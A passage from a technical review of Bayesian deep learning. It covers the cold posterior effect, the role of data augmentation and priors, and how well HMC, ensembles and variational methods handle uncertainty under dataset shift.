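In an accurate simulation, the momentum variables follow a known distribution. Wenzel and colleagues checked how often the momentum for each group of weights fell inside the range that should contain it 99% of the time. The share was 98.9% for the ResNet-20 and 95.4% for the CNN-LSTM, compared with 67.6% and 38.4% without preconditioning and the cyclical step size.

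They also varied the batch size, and a temperature below 1 was best every time. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples improved the ResNet-20's log-likelihood at $T = 1$ only from −0.358 to −0.341. They then compared their sampler with HMC on networks with ten units per layer, using data generated from the prior. The two agreed closely, and $T = 1$ was best for both.

These checks make a crude sampling error unlikely, but they don't show that the chain covered the posterior. A chain's momentum can have the correct distribution even if the chain stays in one region. The comparison with HMC also used only tiny networks. Full-data HMC on the larger networks provided a stronger test a year later.

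### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code from the 2020 study and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. Batch normalisation made little difference. Wenzel and colleagues had already run a similar experiment, removing both data augmentation and batch normalisation from the ResNet-20. Accuracy was 87.1% at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at $T = 0.019$, while log-likelihood was nearly the same (−0.392 and −0.393). They called the result slightly inconclusive.

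The gap closed mainly because the cold posterior got worse without augmentation. Its accuracy fell from above 92% to about 88%, while the $T = 1$ posterior stayed near 87% or 88% with or without augmentation. Someone who wants the highest accuracy from this network therefore still has a reason to combine augmentation with a low temperature.

Augmentation weakens the likelihood. Suppose each image has $K$ altered versions and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. Over many steps, the sampler follows the average log-likelihood of the versions, which corresponds to the likelihood

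$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k, w)^{1/K}$$

When data augmentation produces $K$ versions of each training example, each version counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) showed that this weighting makes the network underfit, and that a low temperature compensates by restoring weight to the data.

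The right weight for the altered versions is less clear, since $K$ crops of one photograph carry less information than $K$ photographs. Wenzel and colleagues argued against adjusting the size of the data set. They interpreted augmentation as a bound on a valid likelihood that averages the predicted probabilities over the altered versions. Nabarro and colleagues later used such an average directly and still found a cold posterior effect, so the undercounting cannot be the whole explanation.

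Data augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result either, because the text experiment did not use it. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same type of network and found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. Colder posteriors were slightly better only on calibration error. The $T = 1$ posterior also beat ordinary training and a deep ensemble on all three measures.

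The two IMDB studies used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in the first and 1/40 in the second). When Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior variance and kept HMC as the sampler, the posterior beat ordinary training at every value they tried. The sampler is therefore a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the prior variance.

### Clean labels and a noisy likelihood

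In regression, a modeller chooses the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to express how noisy the data are. Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that raising a normal likelihood to the power $1/T$ is the same as replacing $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$. The usual likelihood for classification has no such parameter.

Kapoor and colleagues worked out what it implies. If all combinations of class probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, observing one label gives that class an expected probability of $2/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. That is 18% for ten classes and 2% for 100. If we raise the likelihood to the power $1/T$, the expected probability becomes

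$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

which is 92% for ten classes at $T = 0.01$. Real networks are more confident than this at $T = 1$, because images share weights and support one another. The direction is still informative: almost all CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so a model that expects noisy labels will underfit.

Wenzel and colleagues objected that a sharpened likelihood is not a valid distribution over labels. With two classes at 50% each and $T = 0.5$, the sharpened probabilities are 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

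Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, interpreted the missing half of the probability as the chance that two labellers disagree. Suppose that two people label every image independently, and the data set keeps an image only if they agree. Each class then has a 0.25 chance of receiving both votes, which leaves a 0.5 chance of disagreement. With $S$ labellers, the likelihood of a unanimous label is the single-labeller likelihood raised to the power $S$, as if $T$ were $1/S$. The builders of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did select for unambiguous images.

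Aitchison tested this theory in three ways, using SGLD on a ResNet-18:

- **Galaxy photographs:** One set contained the galaxies on which about 50 volunteers agreed most, and the other was a random selection. Lowering the temperature changed the test error and log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the first set and by about 20% on the second.
- **CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image:** The cold posterior effect was large with one label per image and almost vanished when training used all the labels.
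- **Random label errors:** As Aitchison added more wrong labels, the effect disappeared and then reversed.

The second test is weak evidence for the theory. Using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as a low temperature does, so any explanation based on a likelihood that is too weak predicts the same result. The galaxy experiment also used random rotations, so both sets included augmentation. If curation alone caused the cold posterior effect, the effect should appear on CIFAR-10 even without augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues found none. Most plausibly, augmentation softens the likelihood, and clean labels make that softening harmful.

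Neither explanation covers every case. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future rewards of actions. In tests with 50 random seeds at each of five temperatures, agents played simplified Atari games clearly better at lower temperatures. Predicting rewards involves no curated class labels, so the improvement must have another cause.

### Is the prior to blame?

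When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from their prior, each network assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, so the prior was a poor description of what people believe about photographs. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. The effect grew with the depth and width of fully connected networks, which would be consistent with a prior whose influence increases with network size.

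Other shapes of prior have helped only somewhat. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2021 that heavy-tailed or correlated priors can improve predictions. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that, even with those priors, sharpening still improved predictions in convolutional networks trained with augmentation. In fully connected networks without augmentation, sharpening improved accuracy on pictures of clothing by only about 0.25 percentage points.

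Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors on IMDB, using 80 HMC samples for each. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. These differences are too small to explain the gap of at least four points in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. The prior may matter more when data are scarce, since Noci and colleagues found in 2021 that the effect grew as they shrank the training set.

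### A confident prior instead of a low temperature

These experiments changed the prior on individual weights. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) instead put a prior on the network's predictions for the training images. They found that widening a Gaussian weight prior makes networks drawn from the prior more confident but hardly changes the confidence of the posterior at $T = 1$.

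Their starting point was the Dirichlet distribution, whose log density for predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_C$ is, up to a constant,

$$(\alpha - 1)\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log \hat{y}_k$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises as any class probability approaches zero, so the prior favours predictions that give some classes almost no probability. As a prior on weights, however, this density is unbounded and gives no valid posterior to sample. Marek and colleagues therefore clipped each $\log \hat{y}_k$ at a minimum value, such as −10 or −50, and called the result DirClip.

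On CIFAR-10 with augmentation and $T = 1$, DirClip raised the ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require a temperature below 1 if the prior encodes the belief that the labels are clean.

DirClip is harder to use than a temperature. When the sampler started from random weights, it worked only with $\alpha$ above 0.8. With smaller values, accuracy fell to 10%, because the prior pushed predictions towards whichever class already had the highest probability. Starting from a network that fitted all the training data solved this problem.

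DirClip samples were also wrong with extreme confidence on almost 10% of test images, giving the true class a log-probability below −10. The cold posterior made no such errors. As a result, DirClip needed about 200 samples to match the log-likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

The prior can also favor less confident predictions. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, it gives a near-even split between two classes about 300 times the density of a 99% prediction, because the split puts the third class's probability closer to zero. Marek and colleagues designed another prior that favors confidence directly, with density proportional to $(\max_k \hat{y}_k)^{1/T-1}$. When the top class is the correct one, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the sharpened likelihood $\hat{y}_y^{1/T}$, where $\hat{y}_y$ is the probability of the true class. But the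 resulting posterior has too many local peaks to sample in practice, and they concede that cold posteriors remain the practical choice.

By 2026, Sommer and Rügamer had listed the cold posterior effect among the misconceptions that hold back sampling, attributing much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood. The evidence from image classification supports them, but it does not show that $T = 1$ is best in general, because a real model is always somewhat wrong and a temperature can partly compensate for many kinds of error.

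### Temperature in variational inference

Practitioners shrink the prior term in variational inference to stop it from outweighing the data. Multiplying that term by $T$ gives the same optimum as multiplying the data term by $1/T$ instead, so the fit approximates a tempered posterior with temperature $T$, proportional to $p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{1/T}$. In the IVON studies described earlier, $T$ equals the number of training examples divided by $\lambda$, and it ranged from 1 on ImageNet to about 0.00002 in reinforcement learning.

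A tempered posterior sharpens only the likelihood, while a cold posterior sharpens the prior too. Take a single weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it equal to 1, with noise variance 1:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold posterior, $T = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Tempered posterior, $T = 0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The cold posterior keeps its peak at the MAP solution and narrows around it. The tempered posterior also narrows, but its peak moves towards the parameters that fit the data best. Aitchison shows that with Gaussian priors the two differ only in prior width, because a cold posterior with prior variance $s^2$ is identical to a tempered one with prior variance $Ts^2$.

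A low temperature can also help variational inference when the model is correctly specified. Odgers and colleagues showed this in linear regression with the correct prior, the correct noise level and no augmentation. A factorised Gaussian gives predictions that are too uncertain on inputs like the training data, and a low temperature reduces its variance without moving its mean.

In the earlier example with two correlated weights, the approximate variance was 0.195 at both the familiar input (1, −1) and the unfamiliar input (1, 1). The exact variance was 0.10 at the familiar input and 3.9 at the unfamiliar one. Correcting the approximation takes a temperature of 0.51 at the first input and 20 at the second, so no single temperature can correct both predictions.

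Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data, using linear models with 500 fixed features, whose exact posterior they could compute. On test inputs similar to the training data, the factorised Gaussian's predictions best matched the exact ones at a temperature below 1. On shifted inputs, the best temperature was higher, and often above 1. This error comes from the factorised approximation and does not affect HMC. Izmailov and colleagues found that a lower temperature made HMC's predictions more robust to noisy images.

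## Which methods give reliable uncertainty under dataset shift?

Deep ensembles have the best overall record when test data differ from training data, but they do not lead on every measure. Studies of dataset shift measure accuracy or calibration on the shifted data, or detection, meaning how well low confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Full-data HMC is among the least accurate methods on corrupted photographs, but it detects unfamiliar photographs slightly better than a deep ensemble.

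Temperature scaling can change a network's calibration while leaving accuracy and detection the same. It divides the raw outputs of one trained network by a number chosen on validation data. Suppose a two-class network's raw outputs for an input are 3 and 0, which convert to a confidence of 95%. Dividing every output by 2 lowers the confidence to 82%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The order of inputs from most to least confident also stays the same, so detection does not change. Temperature scaling is unrelated to the posterior temperature.

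### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They covered images, text, advertising data and DNA:

| Training data | Network | Shifted test data | Foreign test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet, a small convolutional network | Rotated or displaced digits | Images of letters |
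| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 corruptions at five severities | Photographs of house numbers |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | The same corruptions | None |
| Newsgroup posts on ten topics | LSTM, a recurrent text network | Posts on ten other topics | Sentences from a general text collection |
| 37 million online adverts | Three hidden layers | Randomly replaced category values | None |
| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

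The study compared a single network, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference with a factorised Gaussian. It also tested dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. The table shows results over the 80 corrupted versions of each image test set. The upper quartile is the calibration error that a quarter of those versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: calibration error, median | CIFAR-10: calibration error, upper quartile | ImageNet: median log-likelihood | ImageNet: calibration error, median | ImageNet: calibration error, upper quartile |
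|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | −1.120 | 0.127 | 0.288 | −2.912 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.871 | 0.049 | 0.180 | −2.837 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | −0.771 | 0.034 | 0.174 | −3.046 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | −1.086 | 0.136 | 0.292 | −2.858 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | −0.823 | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result | no result |
| Last-layer variational inference | −1.158 | 0.135 | 0.275 | −3.504 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
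| Deep ensemble | −0.653 | 0.037 | 0.110 | −2.446 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble has the best log-likelihood on both data sets and the highest accuracy under corruption. It is better calibrated than the other methods mainly when the shift is strong. At the median on CIFAR-10, dropout is just as well calibrated. On ImageNet, dropout is much better calibrated than a single network but has a worse log-likelihood.

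Temperature scaling works well under mild shifts but poorly under strong ones, because it divides the network's raw outputs by the same number for every input. Suppose a network's predictions with raw outputs of 3 and 0 are right 82% of the time on ordinary images and 60% of the time on blurred ones. Dividing by 2 gives the correct confidence of 82% on the ordinary images, but it also gives 82% on the blurred ones.

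The ensemble's advantage did not come from its extra weights alone. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. Five members were enough for most of the ensemble's gain.

### Variational inference beyond small problems

Variational inference looked best on the smallest problem, handwritten digits. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but on strongly rotated or displaced ones its predicted probabilities had the smallest squared error, because it was less confident and was rarely both confident and wrong. It also gave the most spread-out predictions on images of letters. The ranking of methods on digits did not hold on any other data set, so results on digits are weak evidence of how a method will do elsewhere.

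To get variational inference working on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues put weight distributions on only one layer in each residual branch of the network, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, fitted the prior's variances to the data and tuned the starting values. The comparison with other methods is therefore partly between different networks. They reported no full variational result for ImageNet, and said the method was difficult to get working there and with LSTMs.

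Variational inference failed outright on the advertising data, with a median log-likelihood of −7.48 against −0.79 for the single network. Its calibration error was 0.254 at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, so replacing more of the category values did not change it. A network that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every advert would give this pattern, since about a quarter of the examples were clicks.

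IVON has since partly overcome these failures. It trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch with slightly better accuracy and calibration than ordinary training, but that comparison used test images without dataset shift.

On the advertising data, the ensemble's median log-likelihood was −0.55, much better than the single network's, but its median calibration error was higher, at 0.100 against 0.097. Dropout had the lowest calibration error, at 0.085, and once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categories, its probabilities also had a smaller squared error than the ensemble's.

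### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues had no sampled posterior to compare with. Two years later, Izmailov and colleagues tested both their HMC samples and the approximations on the same 16 corruptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities, and the drop from accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Loss in percentage points |
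|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| One trained network | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 73.4% | 14.0 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 76.4% | 13.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| SGHMC | 78.2% | 11.2 |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 10.5 |

HMC tied for the highest accuracy on ordinary images but came last under dataset shift, for reasons the next section covers. It trailed the single network by far less than the variation between runs, which was 0.9 points for HMC and 1.8 for the single network. But at the highest severities of shift, the single network was clearly ahead. The two simplest mini-batch samplers were the most robust, slightly better than an ensemble of 50 networks.

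### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Seligmann and colleagues measured calibration on the same kind of images, using a signed measure that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. In the table below, a positive number means a method's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by that many percentage points. The other two columns are for images with the most severe corruption.

| Method | Overconfidence, ordinary images | Overconfidence, severe corruption | Accuracy, severe corruption | Log-likelihood, severe corruption |
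|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | +4.5 | +21.7 | 68.9% | −1.49 |
| Bayes by Backprop | +4.6 | +26.8 | 58.4% | −2.41 |
| Dropout | −0.7 | +14.1 | 62.9% | −1.31 |
| IVON | −2.4 | +8.6 | 61.7% | −1.20 |
| SWAG | −4.2 | +1.2 | 69.6% | −0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.3 | +7.5 | 73.3% | −0.94 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | −9.9 | −8.2 | 72.8% | −0.84 |
| HMC | −6.8 | +5.4 | 59.2% | −1.23 |

Under severe corruption, HMC is 14 points less accurate than the deep ensemble but slightly better calibrated. Part of the accuracy gap probably comes from data augmentation, which HMC did not use. The better calibration does not show that HMC's calibration is more robust to corruption, because HMC is underconfident on ordinary images. Between ordinary and severely corrupted images, its accuracy falls by 31 points and its confidence by only 19, so its calibration shifts by 12 points towards overconfidence,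 compared with 8 for the deep ensemble.

The same reasoning applies to SWAG, which is almost perfectly calibrated under severe corruption because it was too cautious before. A low calibration error on one kind of shifted data does not guarantee a low error when the shift gets stronger or weaker. The ensemble of SWAG models has the steadiest calibration, changing by under two points. It is too cautious throughout, but it has the best log-likelihood on the corrupted images.

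Bayes by Backprop does worse than a single network in every column here, whereas the factorised Gaussian of Izmailov and colleagues beat a single network by more than four points of accuracy on corrupted images. Both methods fit a factorised Gaussian, but the two studies used different training recipes and averaged over different corruption severities, so they do not show whether this approximation makes an image classifier more robust.

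### Real shifts in photographs and text

Blur and noise are convenient for experiments, but real data also shift when someone installs a new camera or a new group of people starts using a service. Seligmann and colleagues ran their comparison on six of the ten data sets in WILDS, a collection with shifts of this kind. They followed the WILDS test procedure and fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of the six. Their last-layer variational method puts a factorised Gaussian on the final classification layers only.

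| Task and shift | Measure | One network | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of SWAG | Last-layer variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | Accuracy | 70.8% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 71.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.140 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Satellite images from other years, worst region | Accuracy | 31.0% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| | Calibration error | 0.526 | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.448 |
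| Cell images from new experiments | Accuracy | 8.3% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Accuracy | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.9% | 53.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.362 |
| Reviews by new reviewers | Accuracy | 65.5% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| | Calibration error | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.154 |

On the three image tasks, ensembles improved accuracy by three to five points and cut calibration error by almost half or more. Adding SWAG to each member made little difference to accuracy. On satellite images from the worst region, even the ensembles' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 27 points.

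Calibration error can mislead when it is reported without accuracy. On the cell images, which have 1,139 classes, IVON on the last layer classified only 0.3% of the images correctly. Its calibration error was still only 0.009, against 0.071 for the deep ensemble, because it was almost never confident in its predictions.

Seligmann and colleagues report that ensembles were less accurate than single networks on wildlife photographs from familiar cameras, but this looks like a mistake. For most of the ensembles, the published scores on familiar cameras are nearly identical to those on new cameras, and a deep ensemble's accuracy is 75.2% on both. The single network's accuracy on familiar cameras is 81.3%. The ensemble figures for familiar cameras therefore probably come from the wrong test set.

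A sixth task was to estimate the wealth of African communities from satellite images. The methods' estimates correlated about equally well with the true values, within the noise of the experiment, except for IVON's, which did much worse. The methods differed more in calibration. The average gap between an interval's stated probability and its actual coverage was 0.38 for a single network, 0.28 for a deep ensemble and 0.21 for rank-1 variational inference.

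The accuracy ranking was reversed for text classifiers. Variational inference on the last layers was about 12 points more accurate than ordinary training for the worst group of comments and four points more accurate on reviews. Ensembles added almost nothing, perhaps because the members started from the same checkpoint. To check whether weaker regularisation explained the gain, Seligmann and colleagues reduced the weight decay in ordinary training. This raised accuracy on the comments, but not to the level of variational inference. On the reviews, last-layer versions of SWAG and dropout did not match variational inference either.

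On reviews, the variational method seems to have fitted the task better in general, rather than being more robust to shift. Its lead over ordinary training was about five points for reviewers who appeared in the training data (73.0% against 67.8% accuracy) and four points for new reviewers. On the comments, average accuracy over all groups was nearly the same (91.8% against 91.6%), so the benefit went to the group on which ordinary training was least accurate.

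The higher accuracy did not come with better calibration. On the comments, the variational method was about as overconfident as ordinary training, and on the reviews its calibration error was more than twice that of ordinary training. SWAG was the best calibrated single model on the comments, with an error of 0.197 in the worst group, and dropout was the best on the reviews, with an error of 0.020. On these results, the choice of text classifier depends on whether accuracy or calibration matters more.

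### Overconfidence in gaps

Seligmann and colleagues also tested small regression data sets in two ways. An ordinary split holds out random examples, while a gap split removes a region of the inputs from the training data and tests on it. On data about the energy use of buildings, Bayes by Backprop went from the best log-likelihood of all the methods to one of the worst:

| Method | Log-likelihood, ordinary split | Log-likelihood, gap split |
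|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.98 | −64.3 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | −1.02 | −22.2 |
| Deep ensemble | −1.24 | −4.4 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | −2.14 | −3.1 |
| IVON | −2.46 | −3.4 |

The 95% interval around −64.3 is ±79, so a few gaps probably caused most of the poor result. This resembles the overconfidence that Foong and colleagues found between clusters of data. IVON also uses a factorised Gaussian and did not fail this way. However, it fitted the ordinary data poorly, with a squared error of 6.6 against 0.2 for the deep ensemble, and a model that is uncertain everywhere scores only slightly worse in a gap.

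In *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) describe variational networks as often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and attribute this to the approximation rather than to Bayesian inference. They add a penalty to the ELBO for confident errors and uncertain correct predictions. After training, they rescale the predictions with a separate temperature for each of two regions of confidence and uncertainty. They report better calibration on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions.

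A penalty of this kind may be what a clinic needs, but it changes the objective, so the optimum is no longer the factorised Gaussian closest to the posterior. Better calibration is therefore not evidence of better inference.

### Detecting foreign images

Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not require classifying them correctly, because they usually belong to none of the network's classes. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, or with house numbers from SVHN. They scored each method by the probability that it is less confident on a random unfamiliar image than on a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison included HMC, a deep ensemble and two specialised detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method.

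| Foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC's lead over the ensemble is too small to mean much on CIFAR-100. It is larger on house numbers, but there both specialised detectors do far better than HMC and the ensemble. Someone who only wants to flag house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles therefore has better tools than an accurate posterior.

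HMC can do well at detecting out-of-distribution images and badly on corrupted ones because only the corrupted images have a correct label to predict. A method that becomes unsure about a noisy photograph of a cat and picks "dog" loses accuracy. A house number belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, so the method only has to be unsure.

Ensembles were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs in most of the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. On newsgroup posts, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about new topics than about familiar ones, and the last-layer methods did worse than a single network. For DNA, the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria and kept only predictions with at least 90% confidence. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its remaining predictions were correct.

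### Galaxies from another telescope

The radio galaxy study by Mohan and Scaife, cited earlier for IVON's calibration, also compared how well the methods detect shifted data. They trained a small convolutional network to classify radio galaxies into two types, using 584 training images and 104 test images from one survey. The shifted data were 117 radio galaxies from a newer telescope with different resolution and sensitivity, and optical photographs of galaxies, which look very different.

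| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.16% | 14.8 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.94% | 12.8 | 40 minutes |
| IVON | 3.07% | 8.4 | 25 minutes |

The error rates are practically equal, since one galaxy in a test set of 104 changes the rate by almost a percentage point. The uncertainty calibration error compares error rates with the spread of the predicted probabilities instead of the highest one. IVON has the lowest value, but its result varied by 4.1 between runs and Bayes by Backprop's varied by 6.1, so the lead is suggestive at best.

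Detection reversed the order. Mohan and Scaife used an energy score, which for raw outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$ is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

averaged over the sampled networks. Outputs of 4 and −4 give an energy of −4.0, and outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 give −0.8, so weak outputs mean high energy. Unfamiliar inputs should have the higher scores. IVON clearly separated the optical photographs from the radio images but could not reliably pick out radio galaxies from the new telescope. Bayes by Backprop did better on those, and HMC was the most reliable.

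The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Mohan and Scaife judged detection from histograms, using the best model from each method, and gave no score like the one for CIFAR-10. Second, galaxies from the new telescope had lower energy than test images from the original survey, although the method assumes that unfamiliar images have higher energy. A rule that flags high-energy images would therefore treat the new galaxies as more familiar than the original survey's. HMC separated the two groups, but an astronomer would need to know in advance that the new galaxies had the lower energy.

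### Does extra spread help a large ensemble?

Results for ensembles of SWAG on corrupted CIFAR-10 images suggest that combining an ensemble with a description of the region around each mode works better than using either alone. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely and found that, on ordinary test data, the combination is no better than a plain ensemble once the ensemble is large.

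They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and data set, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and the energies of molecules. They then built ensembles of up to 20 members, with and without a distribution over weights around each member. That distribution came from SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a last-layer Laplace approximation made more flexible by a learned transformation. They also tested weight averaging alone, which is SWAG without the distribution. The table shows each method's average rank on ordinary test data, from 1 (best) to 5.

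| Members | Log-likelihood: 1 | Log-likelihood: 5 | Log-likelihood: 20 | Calibration error: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight-averaged networks | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace, transformed | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

SWAG is nearly always the best method with a single member, and ordinary training nearly always the worst, but the ordinary ensemble ranks first with 20 members. Drawing more samples did not help the versions that spread samples around each member, because their scores had levelled off by 200 samples. Weighting the members unequally did not help either, because the best weights were almost exactly equal. Shrinking the spread around each member improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case that Jordahn and colleagues tried.

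They suggest one explanation is that members tuned to be well calibrated individually can form an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes with 80% confidence, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Both are right on 64% of inputs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time, but their average confidence is still 80%. If each member were somewhat overconfident, the average would be closer to the ensemble's actual accuracy on these inputs.

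The same caution helps with unfamiliar data. In the detection tests, which used foreign images, financial news and different molecules, ensembles with spread around each member kept a very small lead over ordinary ensembles of the same size, even with 10 or 20 members. The best version depended on the data set and the architecture. On the molecules, an ensemble of weight-averaged networks beat the ensemble of SWAG, so the gain there came from moving the centre of each member, not from the spread around it.

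That small lead can require much more storage. In these experiments, SWAG keeps up to 100 sets of weights for each member, so an ensemble of 20 can store about 2,000 sets, compared with 20 for an ordinary ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues recommend ordinary ensembles for people who can store ten or more members, and a last-layer approximation for those who can store only a few.

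## Why did the closest approximation fail on corrupted images?

The HMC samples are the closest available approximation to the ResNet-20's posterior, yet they classified corrupted photographs less accurately than every other method in the same study. The leading explanation is that the problem comes from the prior rather than the sampler. Some weights have no effect on the training images, so they are as random under the posterior as under the prior. Corrupted images can cause these random weights to affect the predictions. Ordinary training sets the same weights close to zero, so corruption harms its predictions much less.

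### Dead pixels

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black in every image. Black has the value 0, so a fully connected network always multiplies the weights attached to those pixels by zero.

Let $w$ be one of these weights and $v$ all the others. On the training data the output depends only on $v$, so $p(D \mid w, v) = p(D \mid v)$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, then

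$$p(w, v \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid v)\,p(v)}{p(D)}\;p(w) = p(v \mid D)\,p(w)$$

The posterior of $w$ is therefore equal to its prior. The MAP solution maximises the two factors separately, so it puts $w$ at the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

Suppose a corruption sets 100 dead pixels to 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.2, as in the ResNet-20. The input to a hidden unit then changes by the sum of 100 independent random weights, which has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. In the MAP solution, all 100 weights are zero, so the unit's input does not change.

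Averaging over posterior samples does not cancel these changes, because hidden units are nonlinear. If a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 from the rest of the image, the random sum switches it off in about 41% of the samples and raises its average output from 1 to 2.3. In Bayesian linear regression the changes do cancel, so the mean prediction equals that of the MAP solution and only the uncertainty grows, which is what people hope for from a Bayesian model on unfamiliar inputs.

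Izmailov and colleagues also proved that if a dead pixel becomes bright enough, a sampled network's random weights alone determine the class it predicts, whatever the rest of the image shows. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which a Gaussian prior does not strictly guarantee.

### Linear dependence and image patches

The argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant during training, not just to dead pixels, which would be easy to remove from a data set. If two pixels have the same value in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects predictions when a corruption makes the two pixels differ.

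In general, let $c$ be a direction of length 1 such that $x \cdot c = 0$ for every training input $x$. Split a unit's weight vector $w$ into its component along $c$, $w_c$, and the remainder. On the training data, $w \cdot x$ does not depend on $w_c$. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight is unchanged by rotation, so $w_c$ is independent of the remainder and has that same variance. The proof for a dead pixel then applies to $w_c$. If $x \cdot c$ is constant but not zero, the argument still works once the unit's bias is included.

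A convolutional layer uses the same small filter at every position, so a pixel that is always black at the edge of the image does not leave any weight untrained. But the layer acts like a fully connected layer applied to every small patch of the image, so a linear combination of pixels that is constant across all training patches causes the same problem. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so some differences between them are nearly constant, and the posterior for the corresponding combinations of weights stays close to the prior.

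### Evidence from weights and corruptions

On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC reached 44% accuracy and a single trained network reached 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. These results alone do not explain why HMC failed.

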